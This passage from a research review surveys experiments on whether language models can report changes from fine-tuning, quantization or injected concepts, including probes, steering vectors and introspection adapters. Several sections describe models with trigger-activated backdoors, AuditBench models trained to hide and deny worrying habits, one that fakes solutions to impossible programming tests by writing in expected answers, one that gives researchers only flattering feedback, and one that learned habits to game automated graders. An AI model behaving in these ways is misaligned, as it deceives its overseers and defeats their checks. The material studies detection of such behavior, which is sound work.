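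| Original reasoning kept | Decisions that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| All of it, followed at once by the decision | 85% |
| All of it, with room to add more | 75% |
| Only the first half | 37% |

Arditi and colleagues took the 85% to mean that nationality mostly acts through the reasoning. One reader objected that the model may reach its decision before it writes anything, then write justifications and read the decision back from them, because this is easier than finding one word in the application again. The reader expected this reliance on the text to disappear with longer or more varied training. Another pointed out that the reasoning usually ends with something close to a verdict, such as that the applicant is likely to repay. Keeping that sentence almost settles the decision, so 85% is, if anything, surprisingly low.

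*Vestigial reasoning in RL* reports a more direct test, in which the model had to decide without writing any reasoning. Its decisions matched the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. Guessing would give 50%, so the model kept roughly half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing and could apply much of the rule without written reasoning. The rest of the advantage may have depended on the reasoning, or the model may have done worse because it had never practiced deciding without it.

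### Whether another model would be more open

A reader also objected that Qwen2.5 is an ordinary chat model, not a reasoning model trained to work through problems at length in writing. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) supports this objection, finding that reasoning models trained by reward named biasing cues substantially more often than other models did.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found no such difference on loan applications. It compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one, both Qwen models with 32 billion weights. The reasoning model openly used 96 of the 99 factors that significantly affected its decisions, and the ordinary model used a nearly identical share. Neither acknowledged a tendency to favor minority applicants. The study suggests that the two findings differ because a cue planted in a prompt is easier to recognize than a tendency the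 model already has.

Unlike those comparisons, *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined newly trained biases, in the clinical decisions of 163 models. When the models gave the biased answer, their reasoning used race 79% of the time on average, gender 44% and age 9%. A general reluctance to mention sensitive characteristics doesn't explain this order. The race bias concerned drug doses, where race may look like an acceptable medical reason, whereas a loan officer has no acceptable reason to prefer Canadians.

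The loan experiment has a more serious limitation as a test of self-models, because nobody asked the model whether it favored Canadians. Written reasoning explains one decision at a time, and a model that leaves nationality out of it might still describe its habit correctly when asked. One reader suggested why the model might fail to do this when Betley's models succeeded. A model probably has an internal representation of unsafe code before fine-tuning and can already talk about it, so training may only have to activate that representation. It is less likely to already have a representation of favoring Canadians over Americans.

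### Games the models could play but not explain

*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes an experiment that did use direct questions. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to give answers without writing any reasoning first. One task was an invented game on a four-by-four board, where a piece can capture its opponent only when it moves from certain "hot" squares. The models got better at choosing moves, but the reasons they gave were made up. One such reason was that a move's validity depended on whether the square between the two pieces was hot.

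The researchers then used rewards to train both models on the game, letting them reason freely before each move. Both learned to play it, but neither could state the rules. Before training, both had correctly said they didn't know the rules. Afterward, Llama made up rules, while gpt-oss-20b still said it didn't know any.

Both models could usually explain one easier task, sorting numbers into increasing order, but they may have been guessing. In an early version of another task, which required looking up two numbers and adding them, the models described the rule correctly fairly often. The researchers then discovered that the models had guessed it about as often before any training, so the correct descriptions didn't show self-knowledge.

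These failures don't all show a lack of self-knowledge. The training was narrow, and long training on chess damaged the models' ability to explain chess moves coherently. A model that can no longer discuss chess can't report how it plays, even if it has that information.

### Recipes without garlic or butter

Agarwal asked the recipe models about the five ingredients they had learned to leave out (garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar). For each of 100 new dishes, Agarwal asked the model to list the ingredients it would use, then any others that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. In a separate question, Agarwal told the model that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients and asked which ones.

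| Measure | Untrained | Supervised | Rewarded for avoiding | Two-part reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own ingredient lists free of all five | 4% | 90% | 92% | 3% |
| Lists for a professional chef that include at least one | 93% | 36% | 14% | 91% |
| Average number named as avoided, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Names at least one when told it was trained to avoid some | 65% | 19% | 19% | 65% |

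When the original model named butter as something it would avoid, it was probably going along with a question that assumed it avoided something. It did the same when told, falsely, that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients. Nobody had trained it to avoid anything, and 96% of its own lists contained at least one of the five ingredients. The fall from 0.48 therefore probably doesn't mean that training destroyed self-knowledge.

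Agarwal rewarded the model in the last column for leaving out the five ingredients when asked what it would use, and for including them when asked what a chef would use. When the model got better at one, it tended to get worse at the other, and it ended up including the ingredients almost everywhere. It still got the highest score for naming ingredients it avoided. The score counts the names a model gives, whether or not the model avoids those ingredients.

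A trained model could be accurate without naming all five, since few dishes traditionally contain them all. The recipes from the probing test contained about 1.75 of the five on average. If that is typical of traditional cooking, an accurate count should have risen from near 0 before training to about 1.75 afterward. The self-reported count instead fell by 0.3 to 0.4, which gives a reported share of about −0.2. At face value, the self-model changed in the wrong direction, but there is a simpler explanation.

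The reward penalized words such as "butter" in any context, and a model has to write "butter" to report that it avoids butter. Training that removes the word from recipes can therefore also remove it from the report, as it did from the lists for a professional chef.

Reward training preserved less of the model's ability to report than supervised training did. Agarwal had expected it to preserve more, since the model has to discover what the reward is for. Supervised training used whole recipes, which may have kept some ordinary cooking knowledge intact, while the reward depended only on the missing ingredients. A question such as "Do you cook with butter?" would test this explanation further, because the model could answer yes or no.

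Training the model to state its rule helped little. To the 900 recipes used for supervised training, Agarwal added 20 examples in which the model named all five ingredients as ones it avoided. The average number named stayed at 0.16. When told that it had been trained to avoid some ingredients, the model named at least one in 43% of answers, up from 19%. However, the share of its own ingredient lists that contained none of the five fell from 90% to 78%, so the examples may only have made those words more likely again.

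### Asking about one recipe at a time

The models may do better with questions about a particular dish. Agarwal asked a model what it would personally use in each dish and compared the answer with the recipe it wrote. The model's answers correctly predicted 87.8% of the time whether an ingredient would appear, compared with 83.8% for the best probe and 77.4% for the baseline. Agarwal concludes that the models can access what they have learned but fail to list it on request.

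The 87.8% is weak evidence for that conclusion. The model in this test left garlic out of only 19% of its recipes. A model that omits all five ingredients from about 90% of dishes must omit garlic from at least that many, so this can't have been one of the models that learned to avoid them. Agarwal doesn't say which model it was. A model with ordinary cooking habits could make many correct predictions just by knowing which dishes usually contain soy sauce.

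The models that did learn allow a rougher comparison. When the models were asked what they would use in a dish, 90% of the supervised model's lists and 92% of the reward-trained model's were free of all five ingredients. When they were asked for a recipe, the figures were 94% and 96%, so their answers about particular dishes had followed the change closely. This doesn't show that they knew about a rule, because a model that rarely writes "butter" will leave it out of both the list and the recipe. But a developer would still learn more by asking such a model what it would put in a particular dish than by asking what it avoids.

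### Models whose weights lose precision

Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, which changes the model without teaching it anything. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 values. Eight bits allow 256 values and four bits only 16. If the 16 available values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. A model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, so quantized models can run on cheaper computers.

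Izawa and colleagues quantized four models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They asked each model whether it had been modified, whether it was quantized, and whether its weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question came in 240 versions, to prevent the wording or the order of the options from deciding the result.

The answers were much the same at 8 bits as at 16. Even the unaltered models didn't always describe themselves correctly. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. Results also varied widely between quantization methods. Izawa and colleagues attribute the shifts they saw to damaged performance rather than to the models recognizing the damage.

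Often there was little damage to recognize. For three of the four models, quantization to 8 bits changed average scores on two general tests by less than half a point. A model that then reports no problem is wrong about its weights but nearly right about its abilities. Other versions were much more damaged. For example, Qwen3-32B lost 43 of its 69 points on one test, though only about 4 points on the other, when its weights were rounded to the nearest 4-bit value. Such a version would be a better subject for a study of unawareness, particularly if researchers asked it to predict its test scores instead of the size of its weights.

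The models' activations did contain the information, since a probe could tell the three versions apart almost perfectly after the first quantized layer, though it did no better than guessing before that layer. But a probe can't show whether the information affects what a model does. By contrast, some patients who deny a paralysis still grip a tray as a one-armed person would, which shows that the information affects their behavior.

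The models' writing contained almost no detectable sign of their numerical precision, even in the activations of an unaltered model reading it. A probe on those activations correctly identified 48% of Gemma 3's 4-bit answers, but only 37% of its 16-bit answers and 30% of its 8-bit answers. Guessing would give 33%.

### Teaching models to recognize quantization

Izawa and colleagues tried training unaltered models to detect quantization from text. When the models judged one answer at a time, accuracy rose only from 33% to about 38%. When they saw answers from all three versions side by side, it rose from about 33% to a little over 60%. In the side-by-side setup, the trained models picked out the 4-bit answer more than 85% of the time but were right less than half the time about the other two. Finding the 4-bit answer and guessing between the other two would give about the same overall accuracy.

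A quantized model in ordinary use couldn't make this kind of comparison, because it has only its own answers and no text from its unaltered version to compare them with.

Training on internal states was far more successful at first. The researchers added one adapter to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model and trained it to give the correct number of bits. All three versions received the same text, so the answer could come only from their internal states. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%, including on question wordings not used in training. With the same training on three identical 16-bit copies, accuracy stayed at chance, which confirms that the adapter relied on real differences between the versions.

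But the adapter had learned something very narrow. Its training had used GPTQ, a quantization method that relies on sample text to limit the damage from rounding. When the researchers applied the adapter to 8-bit models made by two other methods, the models always answered "16-bit". Accuracy also fell sharply when GPTQ itself processed the weights in groups of 64 or 256 instead of 128. An adapter trained on two methods together still didn't work on a third.

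The adapter didn't generalize well to other questions either. Quantized models with the adapter more often answered that they were quantized or abnormal, but so did the unaltered 16-bit models.

Izawa and colleagues suggest teaching a model to remember its unaltered state, so that it could treat any departure from that state as a change. This might work for unfamiliar methods of alteration because the model wouldn't need to have seen each one. They also suggest letting models reason before they answer, which these experiments didn't allow.

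### A monitor the models may never have had

Izawa and colleagues take anosognosia as their model, but they caution that patients have lost a monitor that language models probably never had. Some patients briefly recognize their paralysis after cold water is put in one ear, so at least part of their ability to recognize it must have survived. Nothing suggests that the quantized models had a similar ability that could be restored. The adapter gave them a new one, which worked only for the kinds of quantization it had been trained on.

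The questions also differ in difficulty. An examiner asks a patient about a paralyzed arm, and healthy people can easily tell whether they can move an arm. Asking a model how many bits its weights have is more like asking a healthy person how many brain cells they have lost. Few people could answer, and their failure would not be considered anosognosia.

The loan and recipe experiments don't show the loss of a working monitor either. Before training, the loan model had no learned rule about nationality to report, and the recipe model already said it would avoid ingredients that it regularly used. To imitate anosognosia more closely, researchers would have to start with a model that describes itself accurately, alter it, and see whether the description fails. Binder's team came close to this when they taught GPT-4o to predict its own answers and then changed how it answered. Its predictions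 were often wrong afterward, but they matched the new behavior more often than the old.

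## What happens inside a model when a change becomes reportable

Fine-tuned models can report a new preference for risk, but the recipe models failed to list the ingredients they had learned to leave out. These models differed in size, task and training, so comparing them can't show what makes a change reportable. Atkinson and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between two versions of one model from a single training run. Both had learned the same new preferences, but only the later version could describe them well.

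### Shoppers with hidden preferences

The method comes from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). It uses 100 invented characters, who each shop for one kind of product and have five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each of the product's attributes. A positive weight means the character wants more of that attribute. A product's score is the sum of its attributes, each put on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied by its weight. The character always chooses the product with the higher score. The model learns from these choices without being given the weights.

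In the example below, Gregor Samsa is choosing between two washing machines. All the numbers are invented.

| Attribute | Hidden weight | Machine A | Machine B | Early report | Later report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −60 | 20 |
| Price | −100 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −100 | −90 |
| Drum size | −40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 30 |
| Cycle time | 80 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −20 | 100 |
| Warranty | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 40 |

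Machine A scores 54 − 60 − 20 + 56 + 10 = 40, and machine B scores 12 − 50 − 20 + 24 + 10 = −24. Gregor therefore picks A, although it is louder, slower and more expensive.

After training, the researchers give the model new pairs of products and calculate which weights best explain its choices. In separate conversations, where the model can't see those choices, they ask how heavily it weighed each attribute. If the model's choices in this example follow the hidden weights exactly, the early report has a correlation of 0.24 with those weights and the later report 0.85. The early report is roughly what most people would guess about someone buying a washing machine, so it poorly predicts the preferences of a character whose tastes are random.

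These correlations ignore scale, so they don't measure how much of the change a model reports. A model that reported every weight at half its true size would still have a correlation of 1.

Plunkett and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The models' stated weights correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. When the original models answered the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Further training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

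Plunkett and colleagues accept that when the models learned the preferences, they may also have learned to state them without examining themselves. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it is examining itself, which Atkinson's team could do because they used open models.

### Choices change before reports

In Atkinson's experiment, Qwen3-32B's choices already correlated with the hidden weights at 0.82 after 1,000 training steps, and at 0.92 after 3,000. Its reports lagged behind, correlating with its choices at 0.25 after 1,000 steps and 0.83 after 3,000.

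The delay partly depends on how the model answers. In the main experiment it had to answer at once. When the researchers let it reason in writing first, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training. Early in training, the model must therefore have had enough information to describe its preferences, at least when it could reason first. It may have imagined making choices and noticed the pattern, as an outside observer could. This was a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

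Google's Gemma 4 models did not show the delay. The researchers tried 15 training configurations across two model sizes. Some runs with the larger, 31-billion-parameter model produced both good choices and accurate reports. In the other runs with good choices, the correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.3 or less. Reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor, so a developer can't assume that more training will eventually correct a model's self-description.

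### Where the model stores its preferences

Each layer of a model works on the output of the layers before it, so information added at layer 50 can affect the answer but not what layer 40 has already computed.

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, and the adapter changed all of them. Atkinson's team removed the adapter's changes a few layers at a time, starting from either end, and checked when the model's choices and reports stopped reflecting the hidden weights. In the later version this happened five or six layers earlier in the network. The researchers suggest that the model already had some machinery, at a certain depth, for putting preferences into words. If so, preferences stored after that depth could still affect which washing machine the model chooses, but the model couldn't describe them.

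This result alone can't show that the earlier location caused the better reports. A second experiment tested this by restricting which layers could learn the preferences. When the researchers trained all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, it learned to choose well but could not describe its preferences. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it still chose well, and its reports were much more accurate.

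Training fewer layers also means training fewer weights, and that alone might have helped. The researchers therefore also tried leaving the early layers fixed and training only the later ones. The reports were then unrelated to the model's choices or negatively correlated with them. This is good evidence that it matters which layers are trained, at least for this model and task.

It may also help explain the negative correlations in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Atkinson's team speculates that these smaller models store their preferences only in late layers, and that preferences stored there push the reports in the wrong direction. Nobody has explained why late storage would reverse a report instead of leaving it unchanged.

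### Whether choices and reports use the same parts

If a model's reports come from the preferences that drive its choices, the same parts of the adapter should matter for both reports and choices. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with 32 pairs of small adapters. The adapters in each pair learned the same new character's preferences from the same data. One was added to the early version of Qwen3-32B, which reported badly, and the other to the later version, which reported well. The researchers kept only pairs in which both adapters chose well and their reports differed sharply in accuracy.

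The researchers then used attribution patching to estimate how much each part of an adapter contributes to an answer. They turned the adapter up gradually from zero to full strength and divided the resulting change in the answer among the parts. This gave each adapter one list of scores for choices and another for reports. They compared the two lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the lists are unrelated.

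The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36). In the accurate reporters, the adapter mattered most at layer 38 for both reports and choices. In the inaccurate reporters, it mattered most at layer 38 for reports but at layer 49 for choices, which fits the idea that their preferences appeared in too late a layer to be described.

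Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also tested the parts directly. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same amount of the effect.

The 32 pairs provide less evidence than 32 independent pairs would. Every accurate reporter was built on the same late version of the model and every inaccurate one on the same early version, so anything else that changed between 1,000 and 3,000 steps could have affected the scores. To avoid this, the researchers also compared 100 characters within the early version. Characters whose preferences the model reported more accurately had higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.20, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation, and its confidence interval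 barely excluded zero.

The scores of the two groups also overlapped, so a developer couldn't use this test to decide whether to believe a particular model. But the test doesn't require anyone to check the content of the report, so if it became reliable, researchers could apply it to claims they have no other way to verify.

### One added direction

The risk experiments may have a simpler explanation involving steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) made one from the difference between a model's activations for "Please talk about cats" and for "Please talk about anything". When they added this vector to the model's activations, the model began talking about cats without being asked.

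Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model by training an adapter on risky or safe choices, then recorded what the adapter added to the activations as the model processed a training example and a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. An adapter can add something different at every word, but this one added nearly the same direction throughout both texts. When the researchers trained a single steering vector instead, it also changed the model's self-description.

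To interpret the added direction, Wang and colleagues looked for the words it made most likely. For a model trained to play safe, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions", along with "clarinet". They propose that the original model already had an internal representation of caution, which it used for many purposes, and that training strengthened it, affecting both the model's choices and how it described itself.

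Bozoukov and colleagues extended the result to insecure code and to the game in which a model tries to make someone say a secret word, using a rank-1 adapter on a single layer. Its matrix *A* has one row and *B* has one column, so *Ax* is a single number and *BAx* is always a multiple of *B*. The adapter can therefore add only one direction to that layer's output, in amounts that vary with the text. A steering vector is simpler because it always adds the same amount of its direction.

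| Change to the model | Risk | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter on all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Trained steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

Each figure is the share of answers that correctly described the trained behavior. The steering vector did about as well as the adapters on risk and code, but somewhat worse than the full adapter on the game.

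The directions for risk and code were almost unrelated. After the researchers removed whatever the risk vectors shared with the code vectors, at least 92% of answers still described the preference for risk. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that self-awareness is specific to each behavior, and that models may be adopting separate "personas". The experiment shows that the two kinds of training change the model in different directions, but it can't rule out a common mechanism that turns either change into a self-description.

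Models that become broadly harmful may also share a direction in their internal representations. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* describes work in which models fine-tuned on different harmful data came to represent misalignment similarly, and removing a direction found in one model reduced misalignment in others. If that direction also makes words such as "harmful" more likely, it would help explain why such models describe themselves as harmful.

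A single direction is less likely to explain Atkinson's results, because the model had to learn five random weights for each of 100 characters, or 500 separate facts, rather than one familiar idea like "take more risks." It also had to apply the right five weights whenever it saw a character's name. This may be why accurate reports took longer to appear in that experiment and depended on model size.

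### When the behavior depends on a trigger

If the steering account is right, the push toward risk should be missing when someone questions a backdoored model without using its trigger. The model should then describe itself as cautious, or as it was before training.

Wang's backdoored models broadly fit this prediction, since they learned when to take risks but couldn't report having a backdoor. However, the researchers could also create the backdoor by adding one steering vector just before every answer. The model then took risks only after the trigger, even though the vector was added with or without it.

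Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changed what the model looked for in the earlier text, and that finding the trigger then pushed it toward risk. In a preliminary test, they restored the original model's way of searching the text, and the backdoor stopped working. A vector that means something like "check for this phrase" may not give the model a ready way to describe its own behavior. An added direction probably changes the self-report only if it matches something the model can already put into words.

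### Whether this counts as self-monitoring

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, sets four conditions for introspection. A model's report must be accurate, it must depend on the internal state it describes, the model must not have inferred that state from its own output, and the report must not be a direct translation of the state into words. For example, if researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it might answer "I am thinking about love" without having noticed anything unusual.

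A steering vector for risk could work the same way, by making the model more likely both to choose a gamble and to say "risky". Lindsey interprets Wang's result more generously, as a sign that models' awareness of their tendencies comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, warn that training can produce an accurate report that isn't caused by the state it describes. They quote Betley's team, who had accepted that the behavior and the report might be "two different effects of the same training data".

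Atkinson's attribution results are some evidence against completely separate routes for choosing and reporting, because the models that reported accurately used many of the same parts for both tasks. But shared parts don't show that a model monitors its behavior. A monitor should detect a new preference wherever it is stored, yet Qwen3-14B couldn't report its preferences when all its layers were trained, even though it learned them well. These results better fit a model whose reports sometimes draw on the same information as its choices than one that monitors its behavior. Reports that rely on this shared information may fail without warning if later training changes the behavior in some other way.

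### Noticing a momentary disturbance

Stronger evidence for some kind of monitoring comes from concept injection, in which researchers briefly add a steering vector to test whether the model notices. Lindsey told Claude models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

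"Yes" does not directly express an injected concept such as bread, so the model had to register something about its own state before it could answer. Injecting the same concepts didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions. But the model did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Just 2 of 50 answers then suggested that it had noticed the injection.

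*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traces how Gemma 3 (27 billion weights) detects an injected concept. By default, certain features in the model's later layers push it to answer "no" when asked whether it detects one. An injected concept activates many weak signals in earlier layers, which together suppress those features and allow the model to say "yes". Restoring the suppressed features to their normal levels reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depended mostly on other parts of the network.

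The type of training also affected detection. In a series of OLMo models, those with only supervised fine-tuning claimed to detect injections more often when there were none. Reliable detection appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training can also hide the ability. When Macar's team removed the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The unmodified model had evidently been denying many injections that it had some means of detecting.

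*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task in which the model had to say which of ten words, if any, the researchers had disturbed. Three small models located the disturbance 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. These figures are for concepts the researchers had selected because the models located them well. The Llama model also reported a disturbance in 37% of trials that had none.

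Zou and colleagues found that one group of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, affected whether a model reported a disturbance. One or two heads in a later layer helped determine which position the model named. Resetting the first group could stop the model from reporting anything, even when the later heads still carried the position. A model can therefore have the right information and fail to report it, as some disconnection theories propose for patients.

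The models' detection may be fairly crude. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating direct access from inference in AI introspection*, found that models could often detect that something was wrong without identifying it, and then guessed a common word such as "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that they may be detecting anything irregular, whatever its source. It proposes comparing injections with equally odd prompts, since a general anomaly detector would flag both, while a model examining its own state would flag only the injections.

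### Why a lasting change is harder to notice

A model can detect a momentary disturbance by comparing it with the activations around it. If researchers disturb the activations for one word out of ten, the other nine show what is normal. Fine-tuning changes how the model processes all ten, so there may be nothing unaltered to compare them with. Injection experiments also use disturbances strong enough to stand out, whereas fine-tuning can make a small change that fits with everything else the model does.

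Macar's team trained a permanent steering vector that raised a model's detection of newly injected concepts by about 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. The vector itself altered the model's activations, yet when nothing else had been injected, the model said that it detected no injected thought. The researchers had trained the vector to produce that answer, so this doesn't prove that the model couldn't detect the vector. It does show that a model can be very good at detecting brief disturbances while denying that anything has been added to it.

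Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether a model could tell the two kinds of change apart. They injected a concept into the first part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B about it. When they asked a plain question, the average probability of "yes" was only 0.3%, although signals in the layers just before the end pointed strongly to "yes". When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability rose to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% when nothing had been injected.

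The researchers then told the model, falsely, that they had fine-tuned its weights toward a concept. With the same document, its accuracy was 84% after this false description, compared with 70% when they described the injection correctly and 50% for guessing. The model could often detect that it had been altered, but apparently not whether its weights had changed. If a fine-tuned model reported that it had been altered, a developer would therefore still need to compare it with the original to find out how.

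## Training models to report their own changes

A probe can find traces of a change in a model's activations even when the model's outputs never mention it. Several groups have therefore tried training models to describe such traces in words. The aim is to learn about changes that nobody has identified yet, for which there are no known right answers to train on, so the groups practice on models whose changes they already know.

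### Learning from known changes

The tool they train is an introspection adapter, which makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made theirs as follows:

1. They chose an original model, usually Llama-3.3-70B, and wrote down hundreds of behaviors, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or playing down fire risks.
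2. For most behaviors, they instructed the original model to act that way and kept the answers that did. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on those answers, without the instruction.
3. They trained one further adapter, which all the copies share. At each step they added it to a few copies, asked a general question about unusual habits, and adjusted the shared adapter to make the correct answer more likely. One such answer was "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead."
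4. To examine a new fine-tuned version of the same original model, they add the shared adapter and ask the same kind of question.

All the copies get the same adapter and similar questions, but the correct answer differs from copy to copy. The adapter therefore can't succeed by memorizing one answer. Its output has to depend on what fine-tuning changed in each copy.

In a second stage, meant to reduce invented reports, the researchers applied the adapter to copies it had not yet been trained on and had another model score its reports from 1 to 10. They then trained the adapter to prefer reports that scored at least 7 over reports that scored at least two points lower.

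*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had introduced the basic method on a narrower task. The researchers made 4,760 versions of a model, each of which mentioned its own topic, such as basketball, only when a message began with a secret code. They trained an adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on the other 100. A judge scored the reported topics from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when the researchers simply asked the model what topic it had been trained on.

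The adapter still worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, but it failed on other kinds of change. On models that had learned about a news event, the adapter trained on topics scored 1.25, while one trained on news scored 4.22. Although adapters could report a model's behavior, those that Goel and colleagues trained to report the secret code that triggered it got none of the 100 codes right in any of the five models they tried.

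### Larger models and more varied training

Shenoy's team wanted the reports to extend to unfamiliar behaviors, so they used larger models and 682 copies in eight categories, including harmful roles, harmless roles, odd habits and habits that depend on a trigger.

Adding an adapter helped larger models more. Without one, Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion weights all described their new behavior correctly less than 10% of the time, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. With an adapter, the rate rose from 37.7% for the smallest model to 77.3% for the largest.

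These rates are for behaviors that the adapter had never seen but that came from the same categories as its training examples. The grading was also generous. If a model's answers are too long, the judge was instructed to accept "I have issues with response length" as correct, even though it doesn't say whether they are too long or too short. Some of the 77.3% may therefore be reports that name the right subject but not the direction of the change.

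Training the adapter on more categories also helped. With Qwen3-14B, the rate rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. But on AuditBench, a separate set of 56 models that have worrying habits and were trained to deny them, it rose only from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then leveled off.

The 70-billion-weight Llama did better on AuditBench. With the adapter, it gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. An AI investigator identified the hidden habit 59% of the time when it could use the adapter, compared with 53% when it had the next best tool.

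Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on a model that had learned dozens of habits for one purpose, to get high scores from the automated graders that developers use in training. The model reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter, compared with 2 without it, but never reported that purpose. Each of the adapter's training examples had one main behavior to report, so the adapter hadn't been trained to look for a purpose behind several behaviors.

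### Older traits and false reports

An introspection adapter is meant to report changes made to the original model. To test whether it could also report older traits, Shenoy and colleagues used two models with habits from AuditBench. One gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and the other faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected.

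| When the model acquired the habit | Answers that reported it |
|---|---|
| After the adapter's training | 22% and 26% |
| Before the adapter's training | 8% and 10% |
| No adapter | 0% |

The drop is easy to explain. If the original model already has a habit, every training copy has it too, but none of the correct answers mentions it, so training favors leaving it out. The reports didn't disappear completely, which is more surprising and suggests that the adapter does more than pick out differences from the original. Two habits are not much evidence, though, and developers would usually not learn about a fault in their original model this way.

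False reports are a bigger problem. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter often makes models claim behaviors from its training examples, especially when they apply it to the original model, which has none of those behaviors. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* tested eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and found that 59% of all answers described a distinctive behavior other than the one the researchers were looking for. For two of the models, the figure was at least 99%.

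One of those two had learned to switch to French after a trigger. Another model, which had learned to slip French phrases into English answers, reported its habit almost perfectly with the same adapter. A developer couldn't have predicted this difference from the behaviors themselves. Asking more questions wouldn't necessarily reveal the errors, because the wrong reports were consistent.

### Safety changes that nobody planned

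In all these experiments, researchers chose a behavior and then trained the model to have it. To study unplanned changes, Yoshida and colleagues downloaded 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma 3 (12 billion weights) from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

They gave each version and its original the same 1,523 harmful requests, in 13 categories such as cyberattacks and fraud. A judge scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). If the average score in a category moved by less than 0.08, they labeled the model "largely unchanged." They labeled it slightly safer or riskier if the score moved by at least 0.08 but less than 0.60, and substantially safer or riskier if it moved by 0.60 or more.

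The models had become riskier on average in many categories, but they varied widely, and both families became somewhat safer on copyright. Judging by their names, some of the models had trained on refusals or other safety data, so not every shift was an accident. The labels for small categories may be unreliable. Only 20 requests concerned politics and elections, so a single answer that went from 1 to 3 would raise the average by 0.10 and change the label from "unchanged" to "slightly riskier."

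Yoshida and colleagues then asked the models how their safety had changed. They trained adapters on some of the models and nine of the categories, then tested the adapters on other models. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, with the answers grouped as safer, unchanged or riskier.

| Method | Accuracy, familiar categories | Macro-F1, familiar categories | Accuracy, new categories | Macro-F1, new categories |
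|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 12.9% | 9.5 | 22.3% | 12.9 |
| Guessing at random | 33.3% | 29.5 | 33.3% | 32.5 |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 64.6% | 26.2 | 48.4% | 21.7 |
| Probe | 66.4% | 61.4 | 45.0% | 39.4 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6% | 60.7 | 47.0% | 33.8 |
| Adapter that compares with the original | 72.6% | 57.9 | 56.3% | 43.5 |

The marking method makes the 12.9% look worse than it is. A program failed any answer that didn't contain exactly one of five phrases: "substantially safer," "slightly safer," "largely unchanged," "slightly riskier" or "substantially riskier." One of the questions asked whether the model had become "safer, less safe, or mostly unchanged." A model that replied "mostly unchanged" would fail even if it was right, because the phrase on the list was "largely unchanged."

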